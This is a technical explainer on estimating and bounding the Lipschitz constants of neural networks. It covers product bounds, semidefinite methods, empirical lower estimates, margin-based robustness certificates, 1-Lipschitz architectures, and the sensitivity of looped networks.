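The simplest upper bound treats the network as a chain of functions. If one function magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. A layer with weight matrix $W$ magnifies changes by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, and its bias has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU magnifies changes by at most 1. For a network with $K$ weight matrices, this gives

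$$L \le \|W_K\|_2 \, \|W_{K-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2$$

The same method gives a bound for skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block magnifies changes by at most $C$, the sum magnifies them by at most $C + 1$.

The two-unit network shows why this bound overshoots. Written out, it is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2)$$

The first weight matrix has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ and spectral norm $\sqrt8$. The second is the single row $(1, 1)$, with norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the two norms is 4, about 1.8 times the true constant.

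The first matrix stretches the direction $(1, 0)$ most, turning it into $(2, -2)$. The second layer adds its two inputs, so it responds most strongly to changes along $(1, 1)$ and not at all to $(2, -2)$. If the second ReLU is off, it removes the $-2$, and the output changes by 2. Reaching the product bound would require the ReLUs to turn $(2, -2)$ into an equally long change along $(1, 1)$, which no setting of them can do.

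Such errors multiply with depth. If each of 50 layers made the bound 1.8 times too large, the final bound would be almost 6 trillion times too large.

Stopping power iteration early can underestimate a matrix's spectral norm, which can make the product too small to be a guaranteed upper bound. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm and takes a single pass to compute, but it makes the bound looser.

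Scaman and Virmaux developed two methods, AutoLip and SeqLip. AutoLip extends the product bound to any function that software can differentiate automatically, and SeqLip gives a tighter bound for simple chains of layers. SeqLip splits the network at its activation layers. For each one, it searches for the slopes between 0 and 1 that best line up the strongly stretched directions on either side, then multiplies the results. A network with only two weight matrices has one activation layer, and SeqLip tries every on-off pattern for it. In the example above, it would return $\sqrt5$ exactly.

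In an idealised case, where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, SeqLip lowers the product bound by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer, or nearly 100 for five weight matrices. The reduction is smaller in real networks; for AlexNet, an early image classifier, the bound fell from 36 million to 5.5 million. The lower figure isn't strictly guaranteed to be an upper bound, because for large layers SeqLip keeps only the 200 largest singular values and replaces the full search with gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum.

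Scaman and Virmaux also trained small networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant:

| Layers | Estimate from the data | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The estimates from the data were too low by a factor of up to 1.7. The product bound was too high by a factor of about 5 for four layers and more than 1,100 for ten.

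### Semidefinite programming

A tighter method uses a simple fact about activation functions. When a ReLU's input changes by $\Delta z$, its output changes by some $\Delta\varphi$ between 0 and $\Delta z$. It follows that

$$\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta z - \Delta\varphi) \ge 0$$

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that combines these inequalities for all the neurons to prove an upper bound on how fast the output can change.

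The two-unit network is small enough to show such a proof in full. Let the input change by $(a, b)$, and let the outputs of the two ReLUs change by $p$ and $q$, so that the network's output changes by $p + q$. Expanding both sides confirms that

$$\tfrac{16}{3}(a^2+b^2) - (p+q)^2 = \tfrac{8}{3}\big[p(2a+b-p) + q(-2a+b-q)\big] + \tfrac{4}{3}(2a-p+q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(4b-p-q)^2$$

The two products in the square brackets are the ReLU inequalities, so neither is negative, and the remaining terms are squares, so the left side can't be negative. The squared output change is therefore at most $16/3$ times the squared input change, and the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{16/3}$, or about 2.31. This bound is 3% above the true value, compared with 79% for the product bound.

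LipSDP finds these proofs automatically. It gives each neuron's inequality a multiplier, here $8/3$ for both, and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest bound. The rest is never negative exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. An optimisation problem with this kind of condition is a semidefinite program, and standard software can solve it to its global optimum.

Computation time rises quickly with network size. On a nine-core processor, the version with one multiplier per neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. A coarser version, with one multiplier per layer, took 8 minutes for 3,000 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. They split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the bounds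 of the pieces, although each split brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

On networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gave smaller bounds than SeqLip. Its bounds were also close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which Fazlyab and colleagues treat as a lower limit on the constant. For a ReLU network, that limit is valid if all units are active at once throughout some region of inputs, but such a region may not exist. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ is always 0, so its constant is 0, yet the product of its weights has norm 1. The close agreement therefore suggests, but does not prove, that LipSDP was nearly exact on these networks.

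The most elaborate version of LipSDP, which adds inequalities linking pairs of neurons, can give invalid upper bounds. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two hidden neurons. The network closely follows a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the added inequalities allow a supposed upper bound arbitrarily close to zero.

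Two ReLUs are enough to show the mistake. If the input to one rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input to the other rises from 0 to 1, the first input rises more, but its output stays at 0 while the second output rises by 1. The inequality that links neurons wrongly rules this case out. The versions without links between neurons remain valid.

Later work has made LipSDP faster, mostly by not searching for the best multipliers. Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid bound. In the example, replacing $8/3$ with 4 gives a bound of 2.83, which is worse than 2.31 but well below 4. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews several methods that construct suitable multipliers with a special structure. One of them, ECLipsE, gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. Another successor, EP-LipSDP, keeps LipSDP's optimal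 bound and rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues.

Tighter upper bounds are still harder to scale to large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP-based methods as still much less scalable than multiplying norms. For very large networks, people often compute only the product of norms as an upper bound.

### Self-attention needs a limit on its inputs

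Even the product bound is infinite for a standard transformer, because one of its factors, the Lipschitz constant of dot-product self-attention, is infinite on unbounded inputs.

The usual solution is to bound self-attention's Lipschitz constant only for inputs within some radius $r$. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. That makes the constant finite, but it can still be large because it can grow rapidly with the radius. A bound for a whole transformer also needs a radius for the inputs to each attention layer, not just for the original text or image.

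Kim and colleagues changed the attention mechanism instead. Their version computes weights from the distance between two elements rather than their dot product, and it uses the same matrix to prepare both elements for comparison, where standard attention uses two different ones. This attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but the bound they prove grows with the length of the sequence. When changes are measured by Euclidean length, the part of the bound that depends on sequence length rises from about 115 for 100 elements to about 2,640 for 10,000.

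The remaining option is to report only a lower estimate. Khromov and Singh did this for vision transformers, which apply self-attention to patches of an image.

### Comparing the two bounds on trained networks

Khromov and Singh made the most extensive comparison of lower estimates with product bounds. Their lower estimate, the largest Jacobian norm at any training input, was more informative than an estimate from comparing pairs of training inputs. For a small network trained for 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the Jacobian estimate was 19.4 and the pairwise estimate was 8.8.

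Their toy example is a classifier with two inputs, each between −5 and 5. They trained it on 45 points from three overlapping classes until it classified all of them correctly. The Jacobians at these points gave a lower estimate of 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. A dense search over a million points in the square found a maximum of 144.2, so the lower estimate was 6% below this value and the upper bound was 2.7 times as large. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, where many training points lay because the classes overlapped.

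For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training, and in the trained network it exceeded the lower estimate by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh computed the lower estimate from 200,000 ImageNet images, because using all 1.2 million would have taken almost as much computation as training the network. For the smaller ResNet18, estimates from samples of 200,000 images were on average 10.5% lower than the estimate from the full set, so sampling explains almost none of the gap for ResNet50.

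They then tried to raise the lower estimates by looking beyond the training inputs:

- For a small network on one-dimensional versions of handwritten digits, they added the test set and a million mixtures of two inputs. The estimate stayed much closer to the original lower estimate than to the upper bound.
- For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged every pair. The Jacobian norms shifted upwards, but by less than a factor of two.
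- Adding random noise to the one-dimensional digits did not change the estimates significantly.
- For six convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, they moved each training image by up to 0.5 with an adversarial attack and measured the Jacobians there.

The results of the attack on the CIFAR-10 networks were mixed:

| Channels in the first layer | Original images | Attacked images |
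|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 |

The attacked images raised the estimate for only three of the six networks, by less than 5%, and lowered it for the other three. The estimate could fall because the attacked images replaced the original images instead of being added to them.

From these results, Khromov and Singh concluded that the lower estimate is much more faithful than the upper bound.

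### How far the lower estimate can be trusted

The conclusion is about what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which covers only the region where data occur and its surroundings. The Lipschitz constant itself covers the whole domain, and the checks provide little evidence about it because every search on the image networks began at the data. Averages of two photographs and slightly altered photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. The attack also searched for inputs that raise the classifier's loss rather than inputs where the Jacobian is large.

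Khromov and Singh did search the toy example's whole domain, but that example was unusually easy. Its ReLU network has no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output and leaves the Jacobian unchanged. The Jacobian therefore depends only on the direction of the input from the origin. With two inputs, these directions form a circle, and 45 training points are on average 8 degrees apart around it. Images with 150,528 input values can lie in far more directions, and no data set covers them as closely. Khromov and Singh got exactly the same maximum, 144.194, when they extended the toy search to a square twice as wide, because without biases the wider square contains no new Jacobians.

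Scaman and Virmaux found steeper places when they didn't limit the search to the data. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and looked for large Jacobians with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. For the ten-layer network, the estimate from the data was 38, and annealing raised it to 108. For the three shallower networks, annealing raised the estimate by a factor of 1.3 to 2. Scaman and Virmaux suspect that even these values are too low, because annealing fell well short of the grid search on some of their two-input networks.

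The ten-layer network's constant is therefore at least 2.8 times the estimate from the data. It could still be much larger than that, since SeqLip's upper figure for the same network was 820,000.

The case against the product bound is stronger because it doesn't depend on which inputs anyone searched. The bound assumes that the worst directions of all the layers line up, and there is no reason to expect this in a deep network. For untrained networks, *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) also gives a proof that covers all inputs. It shows that a random ReLU network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer and one output very likely has a Lipschitz constant between two fixed multiples of $\sqrt d$, however wide the layer is.

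The product bound, by contrast, grows with the width. With the random weights Geuchen and colleagues use, 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, it is about 156, while the gradient at a typical input has length about 10. With a million hidden neurons, the product rises to about 1,430 and the typical gradient stays at 10. In this case, measuring at a single random input gives the right order of magnitude for the Lipschitz constant over the whole space. For deeper networks, the gap between their proven upper and lower bounds grows exponentially with depth, so the theory determines the constant less precisely. It also doesn't cover trained networks, and training can change the constant a great deal.

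The evidence supports using the lower estimate to judge how steep a trained network is near its data, but the estimate is not an upper limit on that steepness. The two bounds differ by 40 orders of magnitude, so at least one must be very far from the true value. It is more likely the upper bound, but that would not show that the lower one is accurate.

### Growth during training, and the effect of width

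Comparing networks, or stages of training, requires less accuracy. An estimate that is always about 30% too low still shows whether the constant rises or falls. Khromov and Singh used their bounds mainly for such comparisons.

The constant grew during training. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, the lower estimate rose by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 neurons, the factors were 40 and 10. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, may partly explain the growth, because it can keep falling as the network scales up its scores. However, the estimates also grew under a squared-error loss, which gives the scores fixed targets.

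For ResNet50, the trends that Khromov and Singh fitted imply that the lower estimate rose by about 22% between epochs 60 and 90 of training, while the upper bound rose nearly twentyfold. The upper bound is a product of layer norms, so small increases in many layers multiply into a large increase in the bound, even if the network itself becomes only slightly steeper.

As networks get wider, the constant first rises and then falls. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the estimate from the original images climbs from 148 to 756 and then drops to 106. The peak is near the width, between 11 and 12 channels, at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images (50,000). The error on new data often peaks there too, a pattern known as double descent. A network of about that size has barely enough parameters to fit every training example, so its output may have to change sharply to do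 so. Larger networks can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find smoother ones.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the estimate rose at first, then fell once there was more noise than the network could memorise. If the labels are pure noise, a network too small to memorise them does best by giving nearly the same output for every input, and such a function has a Lipschitz constant close to zero.

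## What the constant says about robustness

A classifier is robust at an input if no small perturbation changes the class it predicts. The Lipschitz constant limits how far a perturbation can move the class scores. If the winning class is far enough ahead, this limit guarantees that the prediction stays the same within some distance of the input. The guarantee needs an upper bound on the constant, which an empirical constant can't provide. Even as a rough indicator, an empirical constant means little unless it is compared with the scores.

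### The margin certificate

The margin $m$ is the gap between a classifier's highest score and its second highest. If a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the highest score by $a$ and raises another class's score by $b$, it can change the prediction to that class only if $a + b \ge m$.

The output as a whole then moves by at least $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is never less than $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. It also moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$, by the definition of the Lipschitz constant. Putting these together, $L\|\delta\| \ge m/\sqrt2$, so no perturbation shorter than

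$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the predicted class. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, the radius $r$ is $2/14.14$, or 0.141. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, proves the same result by showing that the difference between any two scores has a constant of at most $\sqrt2\,L$.

The formula can't be improved without knowing more about the network. For example, a classifier with one input and the two scores $7.07x$ and $-7.07x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 10. At $x = 0.141$ the margin is 2, and the prediction changes at $x = 0$, which is exactly as far away as the formula gives.

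The factor $\sqrt2$ is specific to the Euclidean norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states the certificate for every $\ell_p$ norm, using the same norm for inputs and scores. The factor is 2 for $\ell_\infty$, because both scores can change by the full amount at once, and 1 for $\ell_1$, because the two changes together can't exceed that amount.

Bounding each score difference directly can often certify a larger radius, and the CLEVER score estimates such bounds. But a classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of scores. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) trains networks with pairwise bounds, and notes that they become computationally demanding for many classes or very deep networks. It also notes that a global constant can make the certificate too cautious.

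A local constant can help with the second problem. Suppose the global constant is 50, but within 0.1 of the input it is only 10. The formula gives a radius of 0.028 with the global constant and 0.141 with the local one. The local constant applies only within 0.1 of the input, so the certified radius is 0.1.

Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels an image of a cat as a dog with high confidence can have a large certified radius around that image. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size.

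### Why an empirical constant cannot certify

Suppose 10 was only the largest ratio found in a sample, and the true constant is 50. The guaranteed radius is then $2/(\sqrt2 \times 50)$, or 0.028, one fifth of the radius calculated from the sample. If the steep region that the sample missed lies between the input and the nearest rival class, a perturbation of length 0.03 can change a prediction that looked safe for perturbations up to length 0.141.

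The certificate divides by a lower bound on the constant, so any error makes the calculated radius too large, which is the dangerous direction. Certification software that stops power iteration early has the same problem, so Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach each layer's norm from above.

Tobler and colleagues formally checked a published certification program and found flaws that let it certify 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

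An empirical constant gives an upper limit on the radius that a global certificate can prove. If the sample contains a ratio of 10, the true constant is at least 10, so with a margin of 2 no certificate based on the global constant can extend beyond 0.141. If the application needs a larger radius, computing a tighter upper bound on the constant will not help. The network may still be robust at larger distances, but proving it would take another method.

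A loose upper bound still gives a valid certificate, but the certified radius may be too small to be useful. With a margin of 10, ResNet50's product bound of about $10^{27}$ would certify a radius of less than $10^{-26}$, far smaller than the difference between two neighbouring pixel values.

### Reading the constant against the margin

Multiplying every score by 10 makes both the Lipschitz constant and the margin 10 times as large, so the certified radius stays the same. The predictions also stay the same, but the network's confidence changes. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. With scores of 20 and 0, the probability is almost 1.

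A network with a constant of 100 can therefore be more robust than one with a constant of 1, or much less robust despite a large margin. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network was built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

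The ordinary network's margin is 30 times as large, but it falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least $146/\sqrt2$, or about 103.

The constant may grow during training partly because the network's scores get larger. Dividing the constant by a typical margin on the test set removes that effect and lets us compare networks or stages of training.

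The constant and the radius also depend on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the constant becomes 255 times smaller and every radius 255 times larger. Papers on certified networks often write radii as fractions such as 36/255, which is 0.141 on the scale from 0 to 1. A Euclidean radius of this size allows a change of 36 of the 255 steps in one value of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 0.65 of a step in each of its 3,072 values.

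### Steep places that do no harm, and flat functions that do no good

The constant is a maximum, so one steep place can determine it even if no decision depends on that place. Suppose a classifier with one input chooses between two classes by the sign of $g(x)$. The function $g$ equals $x$ up to $x = 5$, climbs from 5 to 6 over the next 0.001, and then rises with slope 1 again. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is 1,000.

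At $x = 4$, $g$ is 4, so the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.004, but the prediction doesn't change until $x = 0$, a distance of 4 away. The steep step doesn't change the prediction because $g$ is well above zero on both sides of it. A local constant for the interval from 3 to 5 is 1, which is enough to certify a radius of 1.

At the other extreme, a constant function has $L = 0$ and is perfectly robust, but it is right only 10% of the time when there are ten equally common classes.

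A small Lipschitz constant can make it harder to fit the data. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, show that any model that achieves a given loss has a constant above some minimum. The minimum depends only on the loss function and the data, so no choice of architecture can avoid it.

A small example shows where such a minimum comes from. Let the inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the correct output jump from 0 to 1 at 0.5. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't jump. For $L \ge 1$, the best approximation is a straight ramp of width $1/L$ centred on 0.5. Its mean squared error is $1/(12L)$, which is 0.083 for $L = 1$ and 0.0083 for $L = 10$. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires a constant of at least 83.

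However, the ramp passes through one half at exactly 0.5, whatever its slope. A classifier that only checks whether the output is above or below one half would make no mistakes even with $L = 1$. The minimum proved by Krishnan and colleagues applies to the loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong predictions.

### Do estimates track robustness in trained networks?

Gupta and colleagues compared Lipschitz estimates with the results of attacks. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each kind at ten widths for 1,000 epochs, keeping the version with the best validation accuracy. Then they attacked each network on 1,000 test images with perturbations of increasing size.

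The lower estimate was the steepest gradient of any difference between two scores, found by adding random noise to every test image 100 times. The upper bound was the product of the layer norms.

Wider networks resisted the attacks better in all three families, even where extra width no longer improved accuracy on clean images. For the fully connected and residual networks, the lower estimate was smaller where robust accuracy was higher. Gupta and colleagues do not report this relationship for the convolutional networks. The upper bound didn't fall meaningfully with width in any family.

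This is some evidence that a sampled estimate can rank networks by robustness, but it is weaker than thirty trained networks might suggest, because only the width varied within each family. Width could affect both robustness and the estimate without either causing the other. A stricter test would compare networks of the same size and accuracy but different constants. The study also didn't divide the estimates by the margins, so a change in the scale of the scores could have hidden a relationship or created one. That may be why the convolutional networks did not fit the pattern, but the study doesn't test this.

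Abduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, treat the Jacobian as a random matrix and derive a formula for the Lipschitz constant in terms of the network's depth, its width and the spread of its weights. They conclude from this formula that wider networks should be more robust, and that shallower ones usually should be too.

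Abuduweili and Liu's formula rises with width until the number of hidden units equals the square root of the product of the numbers of inputs and outputs, then falls. For 784 pixels and 10 classes, the peak is at about 89 units. The formula also assumes that the Jacobian still resembles a random matrix after training, which they leave for later work to check. It leaves out the margin, so a smaller constant would make a network more robust only if the margin didn't shrink with it.

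### The objection from expressive power

If a small constant and a large margin guarantee robustness, one could train a network to be robust by penalising a large constant. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, examined why this had worked less well than people hoped. They blamed the bounds on the constant that people were penalising, not the constant itself.

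They first proved that robust classifiers with small constants exist. Suppose every training point in one class is more than a distance $c$ from every training point in the other. The classifier is a function with a cone of height 1 and radius $c/2$ on each point of one class, an upside-down cone of the same size on each point of the other, and a value of zero elsewhere. Its slope is never more than $2/c$, and its sign is correct everywhere within $c/2$ of each training point.

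For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, so this construction would protect them against perturbations up to 2.29. For handwritten digits, the figure is 2.03. Huster and colleagues admit that such a function would probably do badly on new images, because it is zero away from the training data. But the construction shows that the classes are far enough apart to allow much larger certificates than anyone had achieved.

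In practice, they got much less. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on handwritten digits and penalised the product of its two layer norms. Raising the penalty at first increased the distance at which they could certify images, but heavier penalties reduced accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training images, which suggests that the networks were too inflexible to fit the data under the penalty.

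The product of the layer norms can exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant, even for a function as simple as $|x|$. A ReLU network can compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The true constant is 1, but the product of the layer norms is 2. Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing $|x|$ has a product below 2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

The proof adds up the sizes of the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the steepness at each end. For a ReLU network, this total is at most twice the product of the norms. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the steepness at each end is 1, so the total is 4. A zigzag with nine turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a total of 20, so its product bound is at least 10, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. A penalty on the product therefore discourages turns as well as steep slopes, and a classifier may need many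 turns to separate its classes.

Huster and colleagues called for networks that could represent any function with a given constant and still have a tight bound. Later designs achieved this in two ways, which Brau and colleagues review. One replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within small groups. To compute $|x|$, the first layer outputs $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, GroupSort puts the larger first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Each layer has norm 1, so the product bound is exactly 1.

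The other keeps ReLU but adds a skip connection, as in $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $|x|$. The usual rule for skip connections gives this formula a bound of 3, but layers of this form have a proven constant of 1 when their weights meet a simple condition.

Both designs can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 to any accuracy on a bounded region. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved this for GroupSort in 2019, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved it for residual ReLU networks in 2025. The proofs cover functions with a single output. A classifier with many classes needs several outputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for that case.

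### Networks built to have constant 1

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The number 1 is a convention, because rescaling the scores could change it to any other positive number. This choice lets anyone compute a certified radius directly from the scores after one run of the network, without sampling. For example, a margin of 0.2 gives a certified Euclidean radius of 0.141.

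Most of these networks use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. This also fixes the main weakness of the product bound, which is loose when the directions that different layers stretch most don't line up, because an orthogonal matrix stretches no direction more than another.

There are three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- Add a penalty to the loss that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. This is simple, but the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so the constant isn't guaranteed.
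- Train an unrestricted matrix and convert it. For example, subtract the matrix's transpose and take the matrix exponential. For a 2×2 matrix with off-diagonal entries $p$ and $q$, the result is a rotation by $p - q$ radians.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and use an optimiser whose steps rotate them, so that they never stop being orthogonal.

A network with constant 1 can still have tiny margins, so limiting the constant isn't enough to make it robust. Training therefore has to reward large margins as well as correct answers. Aiming for a larger radius usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat.

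In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. They used the third method and replaced convolutions with a shift, which moves some of the features by one position and so preserves length exactly. Their activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates, an operation that ReLU networks trained with a penalty struggled to represent.

The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those of three earlier designs, Cayley (2021), AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). The last three columns give certified accuracy in per cent at each radius.

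| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

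AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but among the networks trained without generated images it has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius. A single column is therefore a poor basis for ranking these networks. Making LipNeXt four times larger without more data raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Adding images from a generative model prevented this drop. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

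ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder. The largest LipNeXt model classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Another model, which Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%. The corresponding figures for an earlier network, LiResNet, were 18.8% and 14.2%. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized picture, changes each value by less than one of its 255 steps.

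These figures are lower limits on robustness. The output of a network with constant 1 may change more slowly than the constant allows between an input and the nearest rival class, so the true distance to that class may be longer than the certified one. Even so, 0.42, the distance at which the best CIFAR-10 network certifies 55.8% of images, is far below the 2.29 that Huster and colleagues showed to be possible for most training images. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of learning a rule that works on new images, which their construction doesn't attempt.

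Randomised smoothing runs an existing classifier on many noisy copies of the input and picks the class with the most votes, so it needs no specially built network. Averaging the votes over the noise smooths out steep places, so the voting shares, after a suitable transformation, have a known Lipschitz constant. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the top two classes would receive 90% and 10% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.64. The true shares can only be estimated, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Each prediction also takes many runs of the network.

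### Text and language models

Text needs a different measure of distance, because one can't change a word by 0.01. Luo describes LipsLev, a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They train convolutional text classifiers and divide each layer's output by that layer's constant. If one edit can change the difference between two scores by at most 1, and the margin is 2.5, then no two edits can change the prediction.

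Such a certificate is useful for typing errors, but small edits can also change what a text means. "The film is now good" and "The film is not good" differ by one letter. A classifier that labels both correctly can't be robust to every one-letter edit of either sentence.

LipsLev works on convolutional networks. Transformers are harder because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and layer normalisation can lack one too. Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard spread, so it turns $(0.001, -0.001)$ into $(1, -1)$ and $(-0.001, 0.001)$ into $(-1, 1)$, magnifying the difference between them by 1,000. This factor grows as the entries shrink, until the small constant that most software adds to the denominator limits it.

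LipsFormer, from 2023, replaces both attention and layer normalisation, mainly to make training more stable. But Luo notes that the bound for its attention still grows with sequence length. In 2025, Yudin and colleagues derived a bound on the local constant of standard attention and used it to design a training penalty. Luo still calls controlling a transformer's constant an open problem. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

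One can still measure an empirical constant for a transformer language model by perturbing its embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens of a text. But the vocabulary is finite, so almost none of the perturbed vectors correspond to text a user could type. A large ratio of output change to embedding change may therefore reflect sensitivity at points that no real input reaches, and a small ratio doesn't rule out a large change in the output when someone replaces a word.

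## How repeated application changes sensitivity

A looped network's sensitivity depends on how the effects of its steps combine. Each step amplifies or shrinks the remaining influence of the starting state. If the network also receives the input again at every step, which is called input injection, each step adds a new effect of the input to what remains of its earlier effects.

### Loops without input injection

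If one update has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $t$ updates multiply the size of a change in the starting state by at most $L^t$, for the same reason that the norms of layers multiply. With $L = 0.9$, 50 updates reduce any change to at most about 0.5% of its original size. With $L = 1.1$, they could make it up to about 117 times larger.

For the update $f(y) = 1.1y$, $L^t$ is exact, because every step stretches the same direction. It can also be far too large. Take the linear update $y \mapsto Ay$ with

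$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5^t & 10t \cdot 0.5^{t-1} \\ 0 & 0.5^t \end{pmatrix}$$

One step can stretch a vector by a factor of slightly more than 10, so multiplying the one-step factors gives a bound of more than 10 billion for ten steps. The true factor for ten steps is about 0.2.

The long-run behaviour depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, real or complex, and is 0.5 for $A$. If the Jacobian at a fixed point has a spectral radius below 1, every sufficiently small disturbance eventually dies out, although it may grow first. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives a similar matrix with 0.9 on the diagonal and 5 in the corner. A disturbance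 of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to about 19 by the ninth step and stays above 1 until step 55.

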